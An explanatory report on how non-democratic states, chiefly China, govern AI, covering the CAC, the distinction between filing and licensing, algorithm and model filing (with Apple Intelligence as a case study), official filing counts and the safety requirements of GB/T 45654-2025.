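# How non-democratic states govern AI, from China's algorithm and model filing rules to control of computing power

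## Regime types, Chinese legal instruments and the difference between filing and licensing

Non-democratic states regulate artificial intelligence (AI) with tools that democracies also have: statutes, technical standards, registers, inspections, and control over the chips and data centres that AI runs on. China has the most detailed system. Companies there file information about their algorithms and models with a regulator, let officials test many public chatbots before launch, label AI output, and face inspections after launch. The Gulf monarchies and Russia rely more on state ownership of the companies that build AI. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed general AI statutes that classify systems by risk.

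English descriptions of the Chinese system are often confusing, partly because translators render *beian* (备案) as "filing", "registration" and sometimes "licensing", which are quite different things in law.

### Which states count as non-democratic

A common yardstick is the dataset of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. It sorts countries into four regime types, which Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, define roughly as follows:

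- Closed autocracy: the country holds no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basics such as freedom of expression and association.
- Electoral autocracy: multiparty elections for the executive take place, but those freedoms, and the fairness of the vote, fall short.
- Electoral democracy: the elections are free and fair, and suffrage, expression and association reach a satisfactory level.
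- Liberal democracy: on top of this, courts and the legislature constrain the executive, and citizens have civil liberties and equality before the law.

Non-democratic states are either closed or electoral autocracies, and there were 92 of them at the end of 2025, against 87 democracies. Nord and colleagues class China, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia as closed autocracies, and Russia and Kazakhstan as electoral autocracies. None of the six falls in the "grey zone" where measurement error could move a country into the neighbouring class.

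Other indices separate democracies from autocracies differently. The Economist Intelligence Unit has rated India and Singapore as flawed democracies, while V-Dem classifies both as electoral autocracies. Freedom House, a US organisation, uses three classes (free, partly free and not free) and scores civil liberties as well as political rights.

### The party-state and the Cyberspace Administration of China

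China is a party-state. The Chinese Communist Party has its own hierarchy of committees and commissions alongside the government ministries, sets policy for those ministries and chooses their leaders. Some bodies belong to both hierarchies. The State Council, China's cabinet, calls such a body "a single institution with two nameplates", meaning one organisation that can sign under either of two names.

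The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, is a body of this kind. It regulates online content, data and public AI services under its government name, and under its party name it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission's members are the heads of all the important party and state bodies, as Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Kuo (2023) for *In a League of Its Own*. CLAWS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, describes the same arrangement and calls the CAC the commission's executive arm.

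Jamie Horsley's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (DigiChina, 2022) traces how the Cyberspace Administration of China came to hold both party and state roles. The office began in 2011 inside the propaganda system, with a mission to clean up the internet. In 2014 it merged with the office of a party leading group on cybersecurity, and the State Council put it in charge of online content. A 2018 reorganisation placed it directly under the party's Central Committee, so it may not formally be a government agency, even when it does the work of one.

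The CAC makes rules, grants some licences and fines companies, much as a ministry does. As of 2022, however, it did not publish its budget, its internal structure or an annual rulemaking agenda, which ministries normally publish. In Horsley's main example, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in July 2022, after a review of more than a year, and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. DiDi's competitors therefore could not read the reasoning and learn from it how to avoid a fine.

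### The ladder of Chinese legal instruments

China has no comprehensive AI law. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but had published no draft by mid-2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide. Regulators have instead written a series of rules, each for a particular technology, based on older statutes about cybersecurity, data and personal information. These rules differ considerably in legal force.

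Laws, which the legislature passes, rank highest among Chinese legal instruments. The AI example is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, added in 2025, under which the state supports AI innovation and strengthens ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. The article gives companies no detailed duties, but it gives lower-level AI rules a basis in statute.

State Council regulations come next, and few of them single out AI. A 19-article regulation that the State Council announced in July 2026 does so, at least in part. It lets the authorities bar people from leaving China if they break the restrictions on moving critical technologies abroad, AI first among them, according to the Turkish Cypriot broadcaster Kıbrıs Genç TV's *Çin, teknoloji güvenliğini tehlikeye atan vatandaşlarına yurt dışına çıkış yasağı uygulayacak*.

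Departmental rules are binding rules issued by ministry-level bodies. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) places them low in the legal hierarchy but describes them as the main instruments through which agencies impose duties on companies. The best-known AI example is the *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued as its Decree No. 15 together with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, education and public security.

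Some Chinese statutes refer to "CAC provisions" where the usual term is "departmental rules", and DigiChina takes this as a sign that the exact rank of the CAC's rules is unsettled. A document's title can also be misleading about its legal rank. The CAC and three other bodies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025) by notice rather than by decree, and a notice from a Chinese agency is typically a regulatory document without independent legal force.

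Technical standards partly fill that gap. Mandatory national standards carry the prefix GB and bind companies in the areas they cover. GB 45438-2025, for example, specifies the technical form of the labels on AI-generated content. Recommended standards carry the prefix GB/T, and companies may ignore them in theory but may not be able to in practice. Pi and colleagues found that GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, now works as the benchmark for model filing.

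Enforcement campaigns are at the bottom of the hierarchy and make no new law. Officials concentrate on one kind of violation for some months and then announce totals. In April 2026 the CAC launched a campaign against unlawful AI applications, and its targets included missing filings and missing labels. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September, authorities in a nationwide campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These are the regulator's own counts of its activity, and they provide little evidence of how many companies now comply.

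A company can learn very little about what it must do in practice from China's highest-ranking legal instruments, because the detail is in the departmental rules and the standards.

### Notification, registration, filing and licence

In a notification, a company tells an authority about an activity, and the authority does not have to reply. In a filing, the company submits information to a regulator, which issues a number once it accepts the file. A registration is an entry on an official list. In Chinese AI regulation, however, registration (*dengji*, 登记) means a lighter procedure than filing, which local regulators run for applications that call an already filed model. A licence is permission that the law requires before an activity can take place, and an authority grants or refuses it under stated rules.

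Three questions separate the four procedures. The answers below describe how each works on paper.

| Procedure | Must it come before launch? | Can the authority say no? | Can the applicant appeal a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Not necessarily | No | There is no refusal to appeal |
| Registration | Often | Not on the merits | Depends on the rule behind it |
| Filing | Depends on the rule | Only if the papers are defective | Most Chinese filing rules offer no route |
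| Licence | Yes | Yes, on the merits | Yes, by administrative appeal or lawsuit |

In Chinese administrative law theory, filing is only record-keeping. Wang Youhai (王由海, 2023) explains how it differs from licensing in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, an article on administrative filing. A licence exempts one applicant from a general ban on an activity. When only filing is required, anyone may carry out the activity but must inform the authority, which keeps the information for later supervision. Officials should therefore check whether the papers are complete and in the right form, without judging the merits of the activity.

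The older filing system for websites shows how this works. In 2000, the State Council's *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), its measures on internet information services, split websites into two groups. Commercial services needed a licence, and non-commercial ones had to file. The procedure for non-commercial sites is in the Ministry of Information Industry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005), and goes like this:

1. The operator fills in an online form for the provincial communications administration. Sites on certain subjects, such as news, publishing or health care, must attach an approval from the authority in charge of that subject where other rules demand one.
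2. If the papers are complete, the office has 20 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry.
3. If the papers are incomplete, the office refuses within the same 20 days and gives its reasons.
4. The operator shows the number at the foot of the homepage.

Under this procedure, officials must issue the number if the file is complete, even if they dislike the site.

But the same rule forbids anyone to run a site before filing. The fine is 10,000 yuan, persistent offenders lose the site, and hosting companies may not connect a site that has not filed. This looks rather like the general ban that is supposed to mark a licence. Wang criticises this formula, "no activity without filing", as approval logic that has entered filing rules. Timing is a poor test because a website filing and a licence both come before launch. They differ in whether officials may refuse on the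 merits.

Wang also describes what he calls "licence-type filing", in which officials review the substance in advance and anyone who fails cannot operate. He considers this a licence under another name and argues that the state should either abolish it or openly convert it into a licence. The distinction matters because China's Administrative Licensing Law gives applicants rights to appeal and to sue, while most filing rules contain no remedy. Wang argues that courts should review filings too. Chinese courts do hear such cases, but they disagree about what kind of official act a filing is.

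Regulators have another reason to prefer filing. The Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences through departmental rules, but filing requirements very often have no higher basis than such rules. According to figures Wang cites, about 22% of the filing requirements administered by central government bodies come from a law or a State Council regulation, and about three-fifths from departmental rules. Wang thinks this basis is too weak and that only laws and regulations should create filing duties.

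The same ambiguity between filing and licensing applies to AI. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms lets providers file up to ten working days after they start the service, which is close to a notification. For public generative models, scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to licensing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 analysis published under the pseudonym Bit Wise, compares two readings. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms merely lodge their security assessments and need no licence. Matt Sheehan holds that regulators withhold acceptance until the model satisfies them, which makes the procedure a licensing regime in practice. The two readings differ on whether the regulator can refuse a filing. If it never issues a filing number, it has in effect refused, but the company has no formal decision to appeal.

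### Technical terms and the main Chinese rules by date

Three terms recur in rules that depend on properties of the model itself. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its output. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and run the model.

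The list below gives the main Chinese AI rules. Dates are when each rule took effect, except for the non-binding guidance and the court opinion. The dates for the 2022 and 2023 rules come from Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*, and most of the later entries come from Legal 500.

- 2021: *Guiding Opinions* on the governance of algorithms, non-binding guidance that proposed algorithm filing.
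- 1 March 2022: Provisions on algorithmic recommendation, the first binding duty to file.
- 10 January 2023: Provisions on deep synthesis, for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video.
- 15 August 2023: Interim Measures on generative AI services open to the public.
- 2024: AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding, with a second version in September 2025.
- 1 September 2025: Measures on labelling AI-generated content, with mandatory standard GB 45438-2025.
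- 1 November 2025: Recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 on basic safety requirements for generative AI services.
- 1 January 2026: Amended Cybersecurity Law, with Article 20 on AI.
- March 2026: Trial measures on ethics review of AI research and development.
- 15 July 2026: Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction, the work of five agencies according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026).
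- 7 September 2026: Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes, the court's first, as reported in Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*.

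## How China's algorithm filing and model filing work

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to go through two filings. Algorithm filing began in 2022. Companies file online, and the requirement covers many kinds of software, from video feeds to courier dispatch. Model filing began in 2023 and covers only generative AI. Officials try out the product before they issue a filing number. Chinese lawyers call the combination "dual filing" (双备案制). Applications that just call a filed model need only registration.

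### The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms

Algorithm filing comes from the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), which the CAC issued with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. Article 2 covers five types of algorithm that supply information to users: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions.

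These services have to file only if they have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", and none of the rules that use these phrases explains them. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (解石坡、赵攀, 2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, borrow a definition from a 2018 rule on security assessments. That rule covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

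Practising lawyers advise their clients to read this phrase broadly. Xie and Zhao think a service may qualify if it is open to unspecified users or lets users comment or post. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru (王渝伟、杨欣如) write in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)* that supplying information to the public may be enough. Pi and colleagues found that in practice every public-facing AI service in China has to file. For a consumer product, the test is therefore close to whether the public can use it, although the phrase sounds like a test of political risk.

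The procedure is simple on paper. Under Article 24, the provider must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the algorithm type, a self-assessment report and a text for publication within ten working days of starting the service. The regulator then has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, Article 25 requires it to grant the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it refuses the filing and explains why. Article 25 does not allow officials to refuse a filing because they dislike the algorithm.

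Providers must display their filing number on their website or app. They have 10 working days to report any change in the filed information and 20 to cancel the filing after they close the service. The regulator can cancel a filing that a company obtained with false materials.

In 2023 the filing process usually took two to three months, according to Xie and Zhao, because companies often had to correct their documents. Article 24 allows a company to operate during that time. But Pi and colleagues note that some app stores now ask for a filing number before they list an app, so a company that depends on those stores has to file before launch.

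### Deep synthesis and the seven categories

The deep synthesis provisions of January 2023 extended algorithm filing to AI-generated and AI-altered content. Article 19 refers to the 2022 filing procedure but adds a new kind of filer, the "technical supporter", a company that supplies the underlying model or tool to other businesses. One company can be both a technical supporter and a service provider. According to Bit Wise, Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for its products for business clients.

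The CAC's online system now offers seven categories, each with its own self-assessment template. The categories are the five types from 2022, except that search filtering has become information retrieval and content filtering, and generative AI has separate entries for service providers and technical supporters. All seven templates cover risk mitigation and users' rights, and Pi and colleagues compared their other requirements.

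| Category | What else the self-assessment must cover |
|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Information retrieval | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Content governance |
| Ranking and selection | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Scheduling and dispatch | Evaluation of decisions, model security |
| Generative AI, technical supporter | Model security, data security |
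| Generative AI, service provider | Content governance, model security, data security |

According to Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a company first files information about itself, and can file information about the algorithm only after officials have approved the first part. It must name a person responsible for the algorithm and prove that it employs them. It then describes the algorithm's data sources, architecture, logic and risk controls. Finally, it files information about the product, covering every path by which a user reaches the algorithm, the number of monthly active users, the controls over personalisation and the protections for minors.

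The public sees very little of each filing. A published entry gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. The CAC releases the entries in batches as Word documents, with no search page, so anyone who wants to study the register has to compile it by hand.

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities in the algorithm filing register as of November 2025, and 76% of the entities had only one entry. The register began with recommendation algorithms, but the two generative AI categories made up about 87% of these entries. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. According to the lawyers and documents behind Bit Wise's account, algorithm filing is fairly easy and largely a formality.

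### Article 17 and the growth of model filing

The 2023 Interim Measures cover services that use generative AI to supply text, pictures, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, providers of services that meet the public-opinion test must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the 2022 procedure.

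On its own, Article 17 adds almost nothing, because the deep synthesis provisions already imposed both duties. It does not mention a second filing for models.

The reference to "relevant state provisions" left a lot open, however. When Xie and Zhao wrote in August 2023, the CAC, the police and the industry ministry each ran their own security assessments, and nobody had issued detailed rules for generative AI. That summer some lawyers spoke of a "security assessment 2.0", because regulators had fallen back on an older assessment for new technologies that also involved the police. Bit Wise describes this as a temporary arrangement. Model filing, run by the CAC alone, replaced it. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had come first and that formal law-making might follow.

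Formal law still does not fully cover the model filing procedure. According to Pi and colleagues, the CAC's manual defines algorithm filing step by step, but the meetings and tests at local CAC offices that are part of model filing have no explicit legal basis.

### From the provincial office to a filing number

Much of what foreign analysts know about model filing comes from lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024. Their accounts conflicted on basic points. Some thought companies start the process themselves, while others thought it always begins with a request from the CAC. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices test models or just forward the papers to Beijing.

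The Guangzhou guide, which dates from mid-2025 or earlier, settles both questions for Guangdong province at least. It describes these steps:

1. The company reports to the provincial CAC office and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It runs its own assessment, writes it up and sets up test accounts.
4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
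5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the file to the central CAC. If it is not, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model, following the office's feedback, and submits again.
6. The central CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical evaluation. It then issues a filing number, or the company has to start the filing over.

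The filing documents include a safety assessment report, the user service agreement, a privacy policy, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A recommended national standard sets the thresholds the model has to meet.

The company must provide two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation switched on and one with it switched off, so that officials can compare what the model produces by itself with what users would see after filtering. This is far more intrusive than algorithm filing, where officials only read the company's own description.

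The 2024 interviews also indicate that companies might fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) several times before the CAC accepted its behaviour. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because if it does not pass, it changes the model and tries again. Some could be stuck repeating this process for a long time. The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for either office and provides no appeal.

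Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, confirm in *China Trends and Developments* that dual filing is still in place. If a product combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms, they write, the search and ranking parts go through algorithm filing and the generative part through model filing. In practice, though, most entries in the algorithm register are generative, so many generative products evidently go through algorithm filing as well.

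Yin and colleagues also report that the CAC is more cautious when reviewing products that rely on foreign software services or overseas infrastructure. Such services lie outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls that Chinese rules require.

### Registration for applications that call a filed model

Many applications have no model of their own. A travel app, for example, might send its users' questions to Alibaba's Qwen model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and display the answers. The Interim Measures apply to the app because it offers generative AI to the public, but the model it uses has already been through the tests.

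According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), local offices register an application, instead of requiring a filing, if it directly calls the capabilities of a filed model through an API or in some other way. Once the application is live, the company must display the model's name and the relevant number prominently or on the product's details page.

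Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without prior approval of substance. The process looks somewhat more demanding in the Guangzhou guide. Applicants for registration don't have to submit a safety assessment report, but the guide otherwise lists the same materials as for a model filing, including test accounts. Successful applicants receive an "online number" (上线编号) instead of a filing number.

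### What falls outside

Model filing applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A developer can therefore train a model of any size, study it and use it internally without a model filing. A service that a Chinese company offers only to users abroad does not need one either, and Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they wait for a filing number in China.

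Under Article 20, the measures also apply to foreign companies whose services reach the Chinese public from outside the country.

Xie and Zhao warn that selling only to businesses does not guarantee exemption. If a business customer uses the model to serve the public, for example in a customer-service bot, regulators may well treat the supplier as serving the public too. A test version with many users may also count as a public service.

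Providers must report changes to their filed information, but a new model version seldom seems to count as such a change. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new filings and only one changed entry, although Chinese developers release new versions much more often than that.

A filing number apparently belongs to a named service and stays the same through most changes to the model behind it. Alibaba's Qwen still uses a model filing number that ends in 20230901, which looks like a date in September 2023, although Alibaba has replaced the underlying model several times since. DeepSeek had only two entries in the algorithm register by November 2025, and the first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous.

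Regulators may still pay attention to updates. Bit Wise found signs of continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch, and such contact would not appear in the published lists.

### Apple Intelligence, from first submission to filing

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, is probably the best-documented case of model filing. The case is unusual because Apple is a foreign company and the features run partly on the phone.

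Apple began submitting components of Apple Intelligence to the Chinese authorities in early 2025, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, a Russian trade-press report that draws on Reuters. Alibaba and Baidu helped adapt the system to local requirements. The authorities paused their review in June 2025, but the report gives no reason.

In March 2026, some iPhone and iPad users in China found that they could switch on Apple Intelligence features. Apple blamed a software bug and removed the access, according to *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* (Ma, 2026). So at least the international version already worked on phones in China, but the features remained unavailable pending regulatory approval.

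The filing went through on 8 July 2026, with iPhones as the stated use. A week later the CAC published it along with six other on-device services for phones, as Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported. The others came from Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. These were the first models designed specifically for smartphones that the CAC had cleared, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The CAC published all seven together, so Apple may have had to wait partly because the CAC was deciding how to handle on-device models in general.

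ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) gives Apple's filing number as Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057. ITHome found it in the updated Chinese permits for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, next to the numbers for two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Tongyi Wanxiang. The digits look like the date 16 June 2025 followed by a serial number. If so, the date marks an early step in the process, more than a year before the filing was complete.

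Alibaba's models already had their own filings, but Apple needed a separate one, probably because it has a model of its own. Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained one for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, according to bdnews24's *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). An application that only passed requests to Alibaba's Qwen could probably have used registration instead.

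The July filing did not cover Apple's other devices. On 9 November 2026 Shanghai's cyberspace regulator announced that Apple Intelligence could also run on tablets and laptops. bdnews24 wrote that Apple had "registered" the service, but the Chinese headline on the news site that published Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) uses *beian* (filing). This was therefore an extension of the filing. Adding a new type of device required going back to the regulator, while a new model version usually does not seem to.

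Test versions for iPads and Macs followed on 17 November. According to etnet's *國行iPad和Mac新增「Apple智能」功能* (2026), they lack the new AI version of Siri and some of that year's other features, but include many features that American users first received with iOS 18.1. Alibaba said in October that the features would reach Chinese users in December. Apple waited roughly a year and a half from first submission to completed filing.

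### The official counts

The CAC publishes running totals for model filings and registrations. There were 64 filed services by December 2023, 188 by August 2024 and 302 by December 2024, according to a CAC report cited in Cui (2025), *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. By the end of June 2025 there were 439 filed services and 233 registered applications, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

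At the end of 2025, China had 748 filed generative AI services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 796 and 481 at the end of February 2026. The CAC's latest notice gives 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026.

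The monthly pace follows from the differences between these totals:

| Period | New filings | Filings per month | New registrations | Registrations per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | not available | not available |
| January to June 2025 | 137 | 23 | 128 | 21 |
| July to December 2025 | 309 | 52 | 202 | 34 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 24 | 46 | 23 |
| March to August 2026 | 316 | 53 | 250 | 42 |
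| September and October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 224 | 112 |

Filings averaged about 50 a month and registrations about 52 over the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 and 28 in 2025. Filings accelerated in mid-2025 and, apart from a slow start to 2026, have stayed at around 50 a month or more. Registrations rose sharply much later. In November 2026, Beijing alone announced 106 newly registered services in one batch.

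A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough review for a smaller group of high-risk models. In August of that year, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. The CAC's 2026 notices contain no formal risk-based split, but registration partly serves the same purpose by moving applications without their own model out of the central queue.

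The algorithm register had about 5,080 generative entries in November 2025, but only 1,183 services had a model filing or a registration at the end of that year. Some of the gap is double counting, since one product can have several algorithm entries, and some must be products still under review. The gap still fits Bit Wise's account that many companies complete the algorithm filing and never have to do the model filing.

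The CAC publishes only successful filings, so these figures don't show how strict the review is. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had been filed. That share is not a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions, which may never have applied.

### Licence or mere registration

Matt Sheehan sees the system as licensing, while Angela Huyue Zhang sees it as merely submitting paperwork. Their views conflict much less when algorithm filing, model filing and registration are considered separately.

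Zhang's reading fits algorithm filing well, because a company may launch first and file afterwards, and officials who receive complete papers must issue the number. It also fits registered applications reasonably well, because their providers deal with a local office and need no safety assessment report.

In model filing, a provincial office tests the product, the central CAC evaluates it again, and either can send it back because of how the model behaves. Bit Wise concluded in 2024 that regulators can keep a product offline if its content controls or safety do not satisfy them, and later evidence has strengthened that conclusion. Under the Guangzhou guide, a product can fail at either level. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content. Apple withheld finished features from its Chinese customers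 until the filing was approved.

Downstream companies had reached the same view even before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. Xie and Zhao quote its explanation that the apps lacked the licence needed to operate in China.

Model filing is a form of pre-market approval, but Article 24 lets the provider of a recommendation algorithm start its service before it files. Pi and colleagues go further than Sheehan and call the whole Chinese system pre-market approval, which is too broad.

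The view that model filing is a form of licensing is weakest on legal form, because model filing lacks the appeal rights that come with a licence. Even the deadline is doubtful. Article 17 sends providers of generative AI to the 2022 procedure, which gives officials 30 working days to decide on a complete file, but Apple waited many times longer. The CAC could reply that a file is not complete until the model behaves acceptably. In that case, the 30 days would never have to begin, and officials would be judging the model itself instead of checking for missing papers. This is very close to what Wang Youhai calls "licence-type filing".

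Model filing gives the CAC the main power of a licensing authority. In one respect it gives the CAC more power, because the CAC never has to issue a formal refusal. It can keep asking for changes, or pause the process, as it reportedly did with Apple.

Chinese legal scholars have been arguing for filing to return to something closer to record-keeping. Liu Tianlong (刘田龙, 2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, writes that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed and argues for treating it as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that records information without creating or removing rights. For generative AI, the journal article *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) proposes giving the authorities a clear duty to receive the materials and review them for procedure. It also proposes that they tell applicants what to correct and apply different review standards to different categories.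 Such rules would make it much harder for an office to hold a model back indefinitely without ever refusing it.

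## The safety tests a model must pass before filing in China

A company tests its own model before giving officials access to it, and includes the results in its filing documents. A technical standard sets the tests and also covers how to choose training data, which words to block and how many questions to put to the model. Many of the standard's requirements are qualitative, but the main tests of training data and of the model's answers have numerical pass marks.

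### From TC260-003 to GB/T 45654-2025

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first version of the safety tests in February 2024 as TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It was a technical document, which has a lower status than a national standard. A draft national standard followed in May 2024.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. It has the same title as the earlier text. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) in the title can mean either "safety" or "security", so English sources use both.

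Both versions set the same pass marks. The main changes are to what developers must sample and which topics the text covers.

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items from the whole set | 4,000 items each for text, images, audio and video |
| Check of the model's answers | Three samples of 1,000: by hand, by keyword and by classifier | Two samples of 1,000: by hand and by technical tools |
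| Another company's foundation model | Must have a filing | No rule |
| Chips and software | Assess the security of supply | No rule |
| Signatures on the assessment report | Three responsible positions | No rule |
| Users who keep entering banned content | Act after three times in a row or five in a day | The provider sets the number |
| Deception, self-replication, weapons | One sentence urging caution | No mention |

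The old rule on foundation models confused companies. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the May 2024 draft, reports that some thought the rule banned products built on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3. Some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still file such a product if it had fine-tuned the model enough. The rule has since been removed, but that does not oblige the CAC to accept a foreign model.

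### The 31 risks

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition |
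| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, using someone's likeness without permission, breach of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in, for example, medical information or counselling |

The first three groups follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost item by item, so a binding rule already prohibits most of these risks. Four of the 31 risks are catch-all entries, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The first group is usually called political, and this section uses that label, although the group also includes terrorism and pornography.

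### Choosing and sampling the training data

Chinese industry analysts describe the approach to training data as "safe in, safe out". The idea is that a model will not produce unwanted content if it never learned from any. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a developer checks its data several times:

1. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it samples the content. If more than 5% contains illegal or unhealthy information, it may not collect from that source. This term covers the 29 risks in the first four groups.
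2. After collecting, it samples each source again. If the share is above 5%, it may not train on the data.
3. It filters all the data with keywords, classifiers or manual checks.
4. It samples the filtered data. People check at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be clean. Keywords and classifiers check at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% must be clean.

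The developer also needs proof of where the data came from: licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, collection records for data it gathered itself, and users' authorisation for anything they typed in. It may not scrape websites that forbid scraping. Foreign data is allowed if the developer combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

These paperwork rules are probably the easiest to evade. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on data sources and intellectual property are hard to enforce, and an anonymous tech worker in Beijing argued that companies can conceal non-compliant data. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly asked for looser controls on training data and more reliance on controls over output. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the final standard, also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements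 while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Annotation rules

Annotators label or write examples from which a model learns how to respond. The developer must train and test them, and authorise only those who pass. Nobody may both label and review data within the same task.

The rules separate functional annotation, which teaches the model to perform tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to avoid the listed risks. For functional annotation, the developer checks a sample of each batch, redoing the batch if the sample contains errors and discarding it if the sample contains illegal or unhealthy information. For safety annotation, a reviewer must approve every item.

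An assessor reads the rules and the training records, looks at ten or more sets of task records, and decides whether they comply, with no set percentage to reach. TC260-003 required safety annotation rules to cover all 31 risks, but the final text makes this optional.

### Keyword lists and classifiers

The developer needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords and must update it at least once a week. The library must cover the 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each type of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the developer chooses what the other 7,500 cover.

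Classifiers are machine learning models that sort content into categories, in this case by risk. Unlike the keyword library, they must cover all 31 risks.

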